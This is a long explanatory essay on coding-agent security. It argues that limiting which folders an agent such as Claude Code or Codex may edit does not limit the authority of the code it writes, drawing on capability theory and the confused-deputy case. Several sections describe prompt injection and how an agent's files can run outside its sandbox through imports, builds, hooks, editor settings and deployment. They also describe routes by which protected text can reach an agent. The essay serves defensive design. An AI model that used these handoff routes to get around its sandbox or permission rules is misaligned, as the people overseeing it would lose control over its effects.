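# Why restricting where an agent writes code fails to restrict what that code does

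## What does it mean to limit where a coding agent writes?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands on a computer through tools. Its users often set a path limit, a rule that lets the agent change files only in certain folders. A path is a file's address within a tree of folders. Software can check a path limit easily, and two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, come with ways to set one. A path limit controls where the agent's code is saved, but it doesn't change the permissions of the program that later runs the code, which determine what the code can do.

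### The agent loop

Without tools, a language model can only return text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools and carries out its tool calls. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also includes sandboxes, memory, permission boundaries and feedback channels in the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs this cycle. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to run. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat hundreds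 of times before the model returns a plain message, which ends the turn and gives control back to the user. The model has no direct access to the disk, so every edit and command passes through the harness, which can refuse it.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the ordinary example of a user asking the agent to fix failing tests. The agent may run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the suite again, so it both writes and runs code within one loop. That loop is short, but Bolin points out that an agent's main output is often the code it leaves on the user's machine, while the closing message only marks the end of the turn. If the program is useful, most of its runs will happen after that message.

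The loop also explains prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a file, web page or tool output as an instruction. The harness puts tool output into the same prompt as the user's request, so if the agent opens a web page where a stranger has written instructions for language models, the model receives them and may follow them.

### Where the rule can sit

A path limit can be set in the harness, the operating system or the shared repository, and people rely on it for different things in each place.

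In the harness, the rule applies to the edit tool, which the model calls to change a file. Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's permissions describes rules that allow an edit, forbid it, or require the user's approval, each with a pattern for the paths it covers. The harness checks the rules that forbid edits first, then those that require approval, then those that allow edits, and applies the first match. The user could also tell the model to stay inside a folder, but that only influences what the model tries to do, while the harness enforces the rule regardless.

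Claude Code applies edit rules to its own file tools, to the common file commands it can recognise in a shell command, and to output that a command redirects into a file, but not to a Python script that opens files itself. People want such a rule to protect paths that Claude should never touch, for which the University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* recommends a centrally managed ban. The rule does protect those paths from edits made through the edit tool.

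The operating system can limit where the script writes. When the agent runs a command, the harness can have the operating system start it inside a process sandbox, which restricts the running program and every program it starts. Users have to switch on Claude Code's sandbox. By default, according to Anthropic's documentation, it lets a command write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Codex turns its sandbox on in its default mode, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* notes that version-control commands, package managers and test runners all inherit the boundary when Codex starts them. So a test that tries to overwrite a file in the user's home folder will fail, whatever method it uses.

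Both sandboxes wrap the commands that the agent runs, but they don't cover all of its tools. Claude Code's own file tools work outside its sandbox and are subject to the edit rules instead, and Bolin says that tools which Codex gets from outside servers must enforce their own limits. Commands that the developer types also usually run outside the sandbox, with the same access as in any terminal.

People expect more from the sandbox than from the edit rule. They hope for fewer interruptions, since users who are asked to approve every command learn to click "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut such prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. People also hope for safety that doesn't depend on the model behaving well. OpenAI tells users that they are trusting "enforced limits" and not just the agent's intentions. Anthropic goes further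 and writes that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", provided that the sandbox restricts both the network and the disk. That claim applies to processes inside the sandbox, but a process outside it can still load a file that the agent leaves in the working folder.

The repository rule takes effect later, when a change leaves the agent's machine. A repository is the shared store of a project's files and their history. Developers push their changes to it and usually propose them for merging into the main version. GitHub, which hosts repositories, offers one rule that requires review of changes to chosen folders and another that blocks changes to them.

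The reviewing rule relies on a list that assigns owners to paths. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, GitHub automatically requests an owner's review when someone proposes a change to their files, and an administrator can require an owner's approval before merging. If a path has several owners, one approval is enough. The list is itself a file in the repository, so GitHub advises giving it an owner too; otherwise someone could edit it to remove the reviewers.

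The blocking rule refuses any push that changes a named path, according to GitHub's *About rulesets*. In August 2026 GitHub added exceptions to the rule, according to *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026). An administrator can now block changes to a whole repository except for one folder, which is the kind of rule one would want for an agent. Since the rule applies to every push, human developers would then need to be on the list of people who may bypass it.

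Teams expect repository rules to ensure that the right person reviews a change or that sensitive folders stay unchanged. Both kinds of rule depend on where the change is made. If code in one folder alters data that belongs to another team, the folder's owner gets the review request, and the other team isn't notified unless it also owns that folder.

### Files, processes and accounts

To see what all these rules leave open, it helps to have a few terms from operating systems straight.

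A file is a named sequence of bytes on a disk. A program in a file does nothing. Casanova, in *The Process Abstraction*, a set of lecture slides, calls it a passive entity, which becomes a process when the operating system loads it into memory and the processor starts on its instructions. Loading copies the program and leaves the file where it was, so one file can give rise to any number of processes, on different days and at the hands of different people. (A Python script takes a small detour, in that the process is the Python interpreter and the script is what it reads. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

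Every process runs under a user account, normally that of whoever started it. When the process asks to open a file, the operating system checks whether that account is allowed to. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) observe in *Capability Myths Demolished* that systems which keep lists of who may use what group processes into broad classes such as user accounts, and they knew of no such system that gave each process separate rights. A word processor and a script downloaded five minutes ago can therefore open the same files if the same person starts them. A process sandbox is meant to give a process narrower rights than its account has. Databases and cloud services have their own accounts, which a program accesses with a password or key that it often finds in a file or in its settings.

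A program uses ambient authority when it can access a resource just by naming it, because the account it runs under already has permission. Ordinary programs on Unix and Windows work this way. A line of code that opens a file by its path includes no proof that the program is allowed to open it, so the same line can succeed under one account and fail under another.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Miller and colleagues contrast this with access lists, where the program holds only the name and the right is stored with the resource. The closest everyday example is an open file handle. The operating system checks the request once and gives the process a handle, and after that the process needs only the handle to use the file. A program that had to do everything through such handles, and could not open anything by name, could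 directly use only what it had been passed.

Writing a file and running it are separate events with separate checks. When the agent saves a file, the harness compares the file's path with its rules, and that check ends once the file is on disk. When someone runs the file, perhaps weeks later, the operating system starts a process under that person's account and checks each request the process makes against the account's rights. Those rights do not normally depend on which folder the code came from, so a script in a reports folder can open whatever it could open from any other folder.

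### The sales report

In a hypothetical example that later sections also use, a company asks a coding agent to write a program that produces its monthly sales report. The agent may write only in the folder `reports/`. The harness blocks edits anywhere else, and the repository rejects the agent's changes to any other folder. The agent puts all of its code in `reports/`.

A runner is any process that executes or loads a file, and the report code has three of them.

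| Runner | What starts it | What it can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test command | The agent, inside its sandbox | The project folder and a temporary folder |
| Developer's terminal | A developer who wants to see the report | The project folder, the home folder, cloud credentials and the network |
| Nightly job | A timer on the company's server | The project folder, the live sales database and outgoing mail |

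Each of these lists extends beyond `reports/` for a good reason. The test command has to write scratch files and test results, so its sandbox allows writes throughout the project, as Claude Code's does by default. The developer uses the terminal for all their work. The nightly job has to read the sales figures and mail out the result, and somebody gave it an account with rights over the sales database long before the agent wrote any code.

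Before adding up the month's sales, the code calls a clean-up function that the agent wrote to remove rows left behind by earlier trial runs. The function picks out the wrong rows and deletes real sales records. No one has attacked the company or planted an instruction in a page. The agent was trying to do what it was asked and made a mistake that a tired human programmer could also make.

The function's file is identical in all three places it runs, but its effects can differ. Under the test command, it does no harm. The sandbox gives it no route to the live database, so it clears made-up rows from a small practice database in the temporary folder, and the tests pass. In the developer's terminal, the outcome depends on the developer's setup, particularly on what the cloud credentials give access to. In the nightly job, the function connects to the live database with the job's account and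 deletes the records.

The damage done by running the code is also harder to undo than the edit itself. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before the agent edits it, so a user can restore the old version in seconds. *How Claude Code works* warns that these snapshots cannot cover actions on databases and other remote systems. The company can remove the faulty function from `reports/` right away, but it will need a backup to restore the sales records.

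## Why is permission to write a file different from authority over its effects?

In the sales example, nobody gave the coding agent any right to the live database. It could edit only `reports/`, yet its code deleted the records. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do directly to an object it can access, while authority is all the effects the program can cause, either directly or through other programs it may interact with. A path limit restricts permission, but the company wanted to limit authority.

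Miller and Shapiro give an example with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read `/etc/passwd`, the file in which Unix systems list their user accounts, and Bob does not. Alice also has permission to send messages to Bob, and sends copies of the file's text. Bob now has the contents, though neither program has broken a rule. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission to read it. That authority depends on both Alice's permissions and Alice's behavior. If Alice stops sending copies, Bob loses the authority even though no permission has changed.

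In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) changed the example to one about writing. Bob may talk to Alice, Alice may write to the file, and Alice chooses to write whatever text Bob asks for, so Bob has authority to write to the file. The sales example closely matches this version, with the agent as Bob, the nightly job as Alice, and the code in `reports/` as the message between them. The one real difference is that Alice could read a request and refuse it, whereas the nightly job runs whatever instructions are in the file, which is worse for the company.

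Alan Karp described the same gap in ordinary websites when replying to Nicol (2026) in *Permity*, a mailing-list thread about the words "permission" and "authority". If only the administrator and the web server have permission to read a home page's file, the server still shows its contents to anyone who requests the page. Someone who checked only permissions might therefore mistake the file for a good place to keep secrets. Karp also pointed out that a program's authority can change when another program starts behaving differently, even if the first program's permissions stay the same. If a developer at the sales company makes the payroll job load code from `reports/`, the agent gains authority over payroll without any change to the rules about the agent.

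The word "authority" can mislead because it sounds like "authorised". Another contributor to the thread, Matt Rice, preferred "ability" for that reason. Some recent work on agents uses "authority" to mean approval. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent's authority stays within a limit declared by the party it acts for, and "capability" means whatever the agent can technically do. In Miller and Shapiro's sense, an effect counts as part of an agent's authority whether or not anyone approved it, so deleting the sales records was within the agent's authority even though no one at the company would have agreed to it.

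### Getting the right and getting the information

Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction from Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*. Formal models of the time could determine whether a user could obtain the right to read a file. Bishop and Snyder objected that a user who could never obtain the right might still get hold of the contents. They therefore separated two kinds of transfer. In a de jure transfer, the user gains the right itself and uses it. In a de facto transfer, the user gets the information through others, usually as a copy, and may never hold the right. (Confusingly, they wrote "authority" where Miller and Shapiro write "permission".)

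In Bishop and Snyder's examples, Abel may take rights from Baker, so he gains de jure access to a file by taking Baker's right to read it. Charlie, at Baker's request, copies one of his own files into a mailbox they share, and Baker reads the copy. Baker's access is de facto, because he never holds a right to Charlie's file. The copy isn't quite as good as the original, since Baker relies on Charlie to copy it completely and won't see later changes. Bishop and Snyder then combine the two cases, so that Abel takes Baker's right to read the mailbox and reads Charlie's text there, which Charlie may have thought only Baker would see.

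To analyse longer chains, Bishop and Snyder draw a graph whose points are either active, like users, or passive, like files, and whose arrows represent rights. Four rules add a dashed arrow wherever information could pass from one point to another without a matching right. The mailbox rule, for instance, applies when one user can write to a place that another can read. They state the rules for obtaining information, then show that swapping "read" and "write" throughout gives an equally valid analysis for sending it.

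The swapped rules connect the agent to the database in two steps. The agent can write to the report file and the nightly job can read it, so the agent can in effect write to the job. The job can write to the database, so in effect the agent can too. The only solid arrow from the agent to a file still leads into `reports/`.

In Bishop and Snyder's graphs, no chain can cross two passive points in a row, because neither point can pass anything to the other. The report file and the database are both passive, so it takes the nightly job to connect them. They were less sure how to classify programs. They observed that a load module, a program ready for loading into memory, could count as active because running it might move information, or as passive if it was known to be secure. They left that choice to whoever applies the model. Someone who relies on a path limit alone has treated the agent's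 program as passive, usually without noticing that there was a choice.

The analysis assumes that everyone in a chain cooperates perfectly, which Bishop and Snyder called prudent but perhaps not very realistic. The assumption often fails for people, since Charlie might refuse, but it is nearly true of a runner, because a process carries out the instructions it loads without judging them. Bishop and Snyder also suggested counting how many cooperating parties a transfer needs, since a large number would be harder to enlist. Besides the agent, the sales example needs only the runner, which a timer starts every night.

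### Why permissions alone give "no" or "maybe"

Permissions determine which programs could pass an effect on, but not which ones will. Suppose an analyst knows every permission at the sales company but not what any program does. If no chain of permitted interactions leads from the agent to the database, the analyst can conclude that the agent can't affect the database, because any effect would need a path. (Miller and Shapiro leave aside covert channels, such as signals hidden in timing.) If there is a chain, the analyst can conclude only that the agent might be able to affect the database. To be sure, they would have to know that each program along the chain passes the effect on.

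An analyst can reliably conclude that a program can't cause an effect only by also checking whether it could do so indirectly, through a chain of other programs. Miller calls an analysis unsafe if it considers only the rights that a program holds or could come to hold, because it misses this indirect access. Predicting the actual effects isn't practical, since they depend on the behaviour of every program involved. Miller and Shapiro describe a middle option, a partially behavioural bound, in which the analyst takes into account what some of the programs do and assumes the worst about the others.

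For example, suppose the nightly job only read a list of product names from a file in `reports/` instead of running the agent's code, and a developer had read the job's code and confirmed that it only prints the names as column headings. The permissions would be the same, since the agent could still write the file and the job could still read it and delete rows. Yet the agent could no longer cause a deletion. The developer would know this from studying the job, without predicting what the agent might write.

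| What the analyst checks | Difficulty, according to Miller | Does it catch indirect effects? | Conclusion in the sales example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rights the agent holds now | Trivial | No | "No", which is wrong |
| Chains of permitted interactions | Easy | Yes | "Maybe" |
| Chains, plus the behaviour of some programs | "Interesting" | Yes | "Maybe" if the job runs the agent's code; "no" if it only prints names |
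| The effects that will actually occur | Intractable | Yes | Out of reach in general |

Checking only the chains also leads people to reject many arrangements that would have been fine, so Miller favours taking some of the programs' behaviour into account. Spiessens and Van Roy's *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems* presents a formal system for doing this, in which the model of each program includes how it passes on information and authority. The system is also meant to be used in reverse, to work out what restrictions a program's behaviour needs.

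Miller's definitions were informal. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) proposed formal ones for a small object-oriented language and worked out how the various bounds relate to each other. This is harder than it sounds, as an example from a mailing-list message titled *authority question* shows. An object never touches a file itself, but it calls a function supplied by someone else that may read or write the file. One can argue that the object has no authority over the file because nothing in its own code reads or writes it, or that it does have authority because Miller and Shapiro count effects that a program causes through others. Similarly, the nightly job's own code may contain no deletion.

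### What is undecidable and what isn't

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer system as a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that user or process has over that object. A fixed set of commands can add or delete rights, rows or columns, but each command first checks that certain rights are present. The safety question is whether any sequence of these commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before. The paper's well-known result on this question can give the impression that nobody can work out where rights in a system will end up.

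Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting table. They constructed a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rows in the table stand for cells on the machine's tape, and rights stand for the tape's symbols and the machine's state. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could predict every leak could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is known to be impossible.

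Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman noted that one can still prove a particular situation safe, and that there can be algorithms for whole classes of systems. They gave one for systems in which every command makes a single change to the table, but acknowledged that such systems aren't very realistic. Even creating a file takes two changes in their model of Unix. The question is also decidable if no command can create new rows or columns, but answering it probably takes exponential time. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and repaired two errors in the paper, one in the proof about the difficulty of single-change systems and one in the treatment of leaks to one particular object, but the main theorem stands.

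Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the theorem as saying that safety is never decidable. They say it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make safety undecidable, but that researchers have proved it decidable for some systems.

One such system is the take-grant model, which *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes as a response to the undecidability result. The model allows only four commands: a user can take rights from someone, grant rights to someone, create a new user or object, or remove rights. Taking and granting each require a right of their own. With these rules, an algorithm can determine whether a given user could obtain a given right, in time proportional to the size of the graph. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented such a linear-time system in 1976, the same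 year as the undecidability proof. Bishop and Snyder built their analysis on this model, and their test for de facto transfers also takes linear time.

So path limits fail for a reason other than undecidability. In the sales example no rights move, and a check on the movement of rights would correctly report that the agent can never obtain the right to delete rows. Harrison and colleagues could represent indirect reading as a right that a command adds and immediately removes, but whoever builds the model has to think to include that command. Bishop and Snyder's test would quickly find the chain from the agent to the database if someone had listed the nightly job as a reader of `reports/`. I expect making that list to be the difficult part at most companies.

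*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in language-model agents, proves that no checker can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever generate actions outside a fixed set of permissions. A harness can still refuse each forbidden call when it arrives, without having to predict it.

### Adding up what the runners can affect

The reasoning about chains suggests a simple calculation. It is a shorthand for that reasoning, and none of the papers above states it as a theorem. To find the effects open to a file, list every runner that may load it and combine everything those runners can affect. Then look at which other files those runners can write, add the runners of those files, and continue until nothing new turns up. (Fred Cohen's work on computer viruses follows similar chains.)

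In symbols, let $R(f)$ be the runners that may load file $f$, $E(r)$ the resources that runner $r$ can affect, and $W(r)$ the files that $r$ can write. The effects open to the file are then

$$A(f) = \bigcup_{r \in R(f)} \Big( E(r) \cup \bigcup_{g \in W(r)} A(g) \Big)$$

where one takes the smallest sets that satisfy the equation for all files.

Together, the three runners of the report code can affect seven resources: the project folder, a temporary folder, the home folder, cloud credentials, the network, the live sales database and outgoing mail. All three can affect the project folder. To keep the example small, we assume that only these runners load anything from the folders involved, so following the chain to further files adds no resources.

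Suppose the company decides after the accident that the agent may no longer run its own tests. Taking the test command off the list also removes the temporary folder, but the project folder stays because the other two runners can also affect it. Six resources are left, including the database, because the company banned only the least dangerous of the three runners and still allows the one that deleted the records.

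Moving the agent to a different folder doesn't reduce the total if the test command can still write anywhere in the project. Suppose the agent can write only in `drafts/`, and only the test command loads code from there. Counting only that command's direct access, the union has two members, the project folder and the temporary folder. But the test command can write code into `reports/`, where the developer's terminal and the nightly job still load it, so their access counts too and the total is seven again. The company could lower the total by stopping the test command from writing outside `drafts/` and the temporary folder, but that would limit a runner rather than where the agent writes.

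A path limit can therefore change which runners load the file, because runners look for code in particular folders, but it cannot change what those runners may do. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a design that reflects this distinction. The harness holds specific rights for each session, such as the right to read files within a certain folder, and checks every proposed tool call against them. It relies on the process sandbox to limit the further effects of the commands it allows.

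The total of seven counts what the runner might affect, so it shouldn't be read as a prediction. In the *Permity* thread, Miller warned against treating authority as mere reachability. The calculation assumes that a runner will do anything its rights permit, which overstates the risk from a job that only prints product names. It can also understate the risk if the inventory is poor. "Cloud credentials" is a single entry, but the credentials might open the live database, and "the network" covers every service that would act on a request from the developer's machine. The total is also a poor measure of harm, since losing the sales records could be a disaster while losing a temporary folder is a nuisance.

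### When a path limit is enough

The calculation gives two conditions under which a path limit is sufficient by itself.

One is that nothing runs or interprets the file. The list of runners is then empty, and so is the union. The agent can still ruin the file or mislead a person who reads it, but no process will act on the contents. Meeting notes that no program opens are an example. Many files that don't look like programs still direct one, so they don't qualify. A settings file can determine which database a program uses, and a page of project instructions can direct another coding agent that reads it into its prompt.

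The other condition is that every runner has only harmless rights. Suppose the test command is the only runner, and its sandbox lets it change only the temporary folder with the practice database. The sandbox then makes the runner harmless, and the path limit helps by keeping the code away from other runners. A program with powerful rights can also be acceptable if it treats the file purely as data and someone has checked that no contents could make it do damage. The job that prints product names is an example, but judging it acceptable requires knowing its behaviour as well as its rights.

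Both conditions must hold for every runner, including any that people add later. A company might let an agent write meeting notes in March, when no program reads them. In June, a developer writes a script that loads the notes and acts on some lines. The script gives the agent more authority, but the path limit doesn't flag the change because it applies only when the agent writes, and the agent hasn't written since March.

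## Whose rights does the code use when it runs?

In the sales example, the nightly job deletes records because it runs the agent's code with the job's own rights. People often call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks the program's rights gets it to use them. The term comes from an accident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. That accident differs from the one at the sales company in a way that affects the choice of remedy.

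### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts an accident that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a system folder named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a statistics file inside SYSX. Tymshare's engineers had given it a special licence to write to files in SYSX so that it could update those statistics.

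SYSX also held the company's billing file. One customer learned that file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for the folder. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had both the customer's rights, because the customer had started it, and the licence from Tymshare. Its programmers intended it to use the licence for statistics and the customer's rights for debugging output, but the compiler could not specify which of the two a request to the operating system relied on.

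Hardy rejects several ways of having the compiler check the file name. The compiler couldn't refuse every name in another folder, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX either, because someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. The name SYSX also didn't exist when the programmers wrote the output code. The compiler could refuse the billing file by name, but the folder held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler for each new one. Hardy concludes that the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence. To notice this, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

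Tymshare first repaired the system by adding a call that let a program "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities it was using. If the compiler tried to open the billing file on the customer's authority, the operating system would refuse. But some programs needed more than two hats, and the system had other kinds of rights that didn't concern files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which would have the customer give the compiler a reference to the output file instead of a name. The customer could then choose only a file they had the right to write.

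### Lending rights by running a program

Hardy also writes that a customer who runs the compiler "yields his authority" to it, and notes that Trojan horses work this way. A Trojan horse is a program that does something harmful under cover of something useful. If Tymshare's compiler had been one, it could have used the customer's rights to delete the customer's files, without needing the licence or a misleading name from anyone.

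| | Trusted program, misleading name | Untrusted code that someone runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the outsider supplies | The name of a file | The instructions themselves |
| Whose rights do the damage | The trusted program's | Those of whoever runs the code |
| What goes wrong | The program uses the wrong one of its rights | The code has rights its author lacks |
| Would "switching hats" help? | Yes, if the program does it correctly | No, because the untrusted code picks the hat |

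The sales company has the problem in the right-hand column. The nightly job has one account and one set of rights, so it can't mix up two sources of authority. Once it loads the clean-up function, the function's instructions are part of the job. Requiring the job to declare which right it is using wouldn't help, because the function would declare the job's own right to delete rows.

Some definitions of a confused deputy are broad enough to cover both cases. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) requires a user who lacks a right, a deputy who has it, a request from the user to the deputy, and use of the right as a result. The nightly job fits if a file of code counts as a request. This usage is reasonable, but it can lead people to look for a misleading name to check when there is none.

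Capability researchers disagree about what counts as a confused deputy. *Is this a confused deputy?*, a mailing-list thread begun by Karp (2025), discusses an example in which Alice asks a service run by Bob which of her files to update, and Bob names one she doesn't want changed. Gernot Heiser replied that Bob was "a malicious trustee" rather than a confused deputy, since Alice had in effect given him authority over all her data. Karp objected that Bob had no permission to write anything and only told Alice which file to write. Karp seems right about that example, because Alice still does the writing and could check the name first. Heiser's description better fits the case where someone runs another party's code. That person lets that code determine both which file is affected and what happens to it, and so treats its author as a trustee, though not necessarily a malicious one, as the sales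 example shows.

With language models, "confused deputy" more often refers to the agent itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent without saying that the task was read-only, and a payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. In this example, the agent has the rights and a stranger supplies the misleading text. With a path limit, the agent may have very few rights, and the rights that matter belong to whoever runs its code later. The first problem can lead to the second when a stranger's text causes an agent to write code that a developer then runs.

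The older term "borrowed program" describes the developer's position more directly. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses it in its glossary for code that someone gives access to their data but doesn't want to release that data. Developers run such programs all day, often without noticing that they have started one.

### How project files come to run

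Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its *Sandboxing* documentation explains that the operating-system sandbox covers the agent's terminal commands and web fetches. The sandbox doesn't cover the editor itself, its extensions, its built-in Git client, the developer's ordinary terminal or the language servers (background programs that analyse code to supply error messages and suggestions). *Sandboxing* warns that a "malicious or unaligned agent" may use these to gain rights it lacks. Its examples are a macro that a language server runs automatically, a build file that the developer runs later, and settings in a nested repository that Git acts on.

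In each example, the agent writes a file inside a boundary, and a tool outside the boundary later runs it. Such a file is a handoff. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) reports that all eight handoffs tested against a command sandbox succeeded once the developer ran the files outside the sandbox. Most handoffs in everyday work are harmless and intended, since people write programs to run them.

The simplest route is an import, which loads code from another file into a running program. The imported code runs in the same process, with all of that process's rights. At the sales company, the nightly job would delete records if it imported the agent's clean-up function, even if a careful developer had written the job and a colleague had checked every line. An import can also load the wrong file. *Workspace Trust* (2021), a post by the makers of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, describes a linter,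 a tool that checks code for likely mistakes, which the editor loads from the project's own folder instead of using the copy installed for the whole machine.

Tests import the code they test, so a developer who runs them to check the agent's work also runs the agent's code, probably in an ordinary terminal. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security problems with coding agents, says that files and processes may outlast the task that produced them and create risks for later tasks.

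A build turns source code into a finished program by running the commands listed in a file, called a recipe. The recipe can include commands that have nothing to do with building. Developers can also start a build without knowing it. In one example from Visual Studio Code, a task launches a build before the application starts, and the build runs unrelated code.

Editor services may run a project's code as soon as the developer opens the project. The programming language Rust has macros that are small programs, and they run while the compiler or a language server works out what the rest of the code means. rust-analyzer's *Security*, a page in the manual of a widely used Rust language server, warns that the tool assumes all code is trusted and runs such macros and build scripts by default. JetBrains' *Project security* describes a dialog that, for similar reasons, asks whether to trust a Rust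 project before the editor opens it for the first time. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* says that the company's security scanning extension may call the package manager to find a project's dependencies, and that a malicious configuration could then run code on the developer's computer.

Version-control tools run code too. Git can run scripts called hooks at certain points, such as before it records a change, and some of its settings name other programs to run. According to Git's manual, cloning a repository doesn't copy its hooks or settings, which makes it fairly safe to clone a stranger's project. That protection doesn't apply when an agent works directly on the developer's disk, because nothing is cloned. By default, Git also refuses to work in a repository that belongs to a different user account, but this check doesn't help if the agent runs under the developer's account,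 because the developer then owns the agent's files. Some developers use a terminal prompt that displays the repository's state, and Zed points out that it may run Git commands every time it appears.

Code's rights usually change most when it is deployed. A build server or release tool copies merged code to production machines, where it runs under accounts that may have access to customer data, payments or mail. The developer who merges the change may have none of those rights, because they belong to the production job, much as the licence at Tymshare belonged to the compiler.

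### Files that look like configuration

Letting an agent edit only configuration is often little safer than letting it edit code, because in many tools a setting can name the program to run. *Workspace Trust*, a page in Visual Studio Code's current documentation, says that some project settings contain paths to executables such as linters, and that a changed path could make the editor run malicious code. The project folder can also hold task definitions, which are lists of commands copied to everyone who clones the repository. In Rust projects, a file that appears only to select a compiler version can replace the compiler with any other program, according to rust-analyzer's documentation.

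Agent makers have responded by protecting some of these files even inside a folder the agent may write to. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex makes Git's own folder and two folders of agent settings read-only. Anthropic documents a longer list for Claude Code's sandbox, including the agent's settings, editor settings, terminal start-up files and Git hooks. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit Claude Code's own files could grant itself permissions or add a hook that later runs outside the sandbox. Hooks, language servers and local tool servers that Claude Code starts run with the user's full access. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* adds that changes to Claude Code's own files can take effect the next time the user launches the program, and advises users to review the paths they left writable after an unattended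 run.

These exceptions are useful only for files that the agent rarely needs to change. The list can't include the source code when the agent's task is to write it, and build files and tests often have to change along with the source.

Visual Studio Code asks the user whether to trust a whole folder. Until the user agrees, the editor disables tasks, debugging and many settings and extensions. It also blocks new terminals by default, because a shell can run code from the folder as soon as it starts. Agents are disabled too, so they work only in folders the user has already trusted, where the other features can run code from the folder. The documentation suggests trusting a folder if one trusts the project's authors and maintainers, but most users will have made that decision before the agent started writing code there.

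### A compiler that may read what the agent may not

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a problem that resembles Hardy's and also includes the routes above. Shobhan Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, runs a coding agent on a fluid-flow simulation program. The agent edits the code, builds it, and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. Some of the files contain models that are unpublished or whose licences forbid passing on the algorithms. The program can't be built without these files, but if the agent reads them, their contents go into a transcript that leaves the machine. Roy therefore wanted a rule that lets the compiler, but not the agent, read those files.

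Four mechanisms were meant to limit the agent's access to the files. The agent ran in a container, which gives a program access only to chosen folders. The harness had permission rules that matched paths and the text of commands, and a sandbox that matched paths. A plain-language instruction file could state the rule in full but couldn't enforce it. The other three could enforce rules, but not based on which program was reading a file. The agent and the compiler ran under the same account, and the agent's shell started the compiler.

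The study assumes an ordinary user who can't change the harness or the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so its negative results don't apply to an administrator. Roy doesn't treat the model as hostile, but doesn't rely on its cooperation either, since it might misread a task or act on text in a file. The user still has to trust the kernel, the container software, the harness, the model service, the compiler and any hooks or policy servers they install. They also have to trust the build files, because whatever the build recipe specifies runs with the compiler's right to read protected files. If the agent can edit the recipe or pass options to it, the build can print a protected file instead of compiling it, and the agent can read the output.

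Roy classified fifteen routes by which protected text could reach the agent:

| Which mechanism refuses the route | Routes |
| --- | --- |
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The container blocked none of them, because the protected files sat inside the project folder. The five uncovered routes use a build recipe, the compiler itself, the version-control history, a hook and a policy server. In each, the agent triggers a program that the rules already allow to run. These figures come mostly from reasoning about the rules and the vendor's documentation. Roy saw two routes blocked in practice but did not run the other thirteen, and no one else checked the classification. The figures describe one setup and don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

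The history of the permission rules resembles Hardy's experience with file names at Tymshare. In both cases, people kept lengthening a rule about names when they wanted to control what a program did with its access. Four revisions over five weeks took the list of permission rules from 14 to 586. The first three added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added no names, but it extended the rules for fifteen commands, which had covered a protected folder, to cover a single protected file as well. At Tymshare, the conditions under which a program could open a file grew until writing them down took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

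Even a perfect rule about opening files would not have prevented all disclosure. An error message can quote a line from a protected file, and the finished program contains the models' numerical constants. Roy accepts both and aims for what the paper calls "bounded disclosure". A user could reduce disclosure further by moving the protected files and the build recipe to a second account, which would build a named version of the agent's code on request and send back a filtered reply. But if the reply contains only "pass" or "fail", the agent can't use the error messages to fix its edits, and if it includes them, it can also reveal some protected text.

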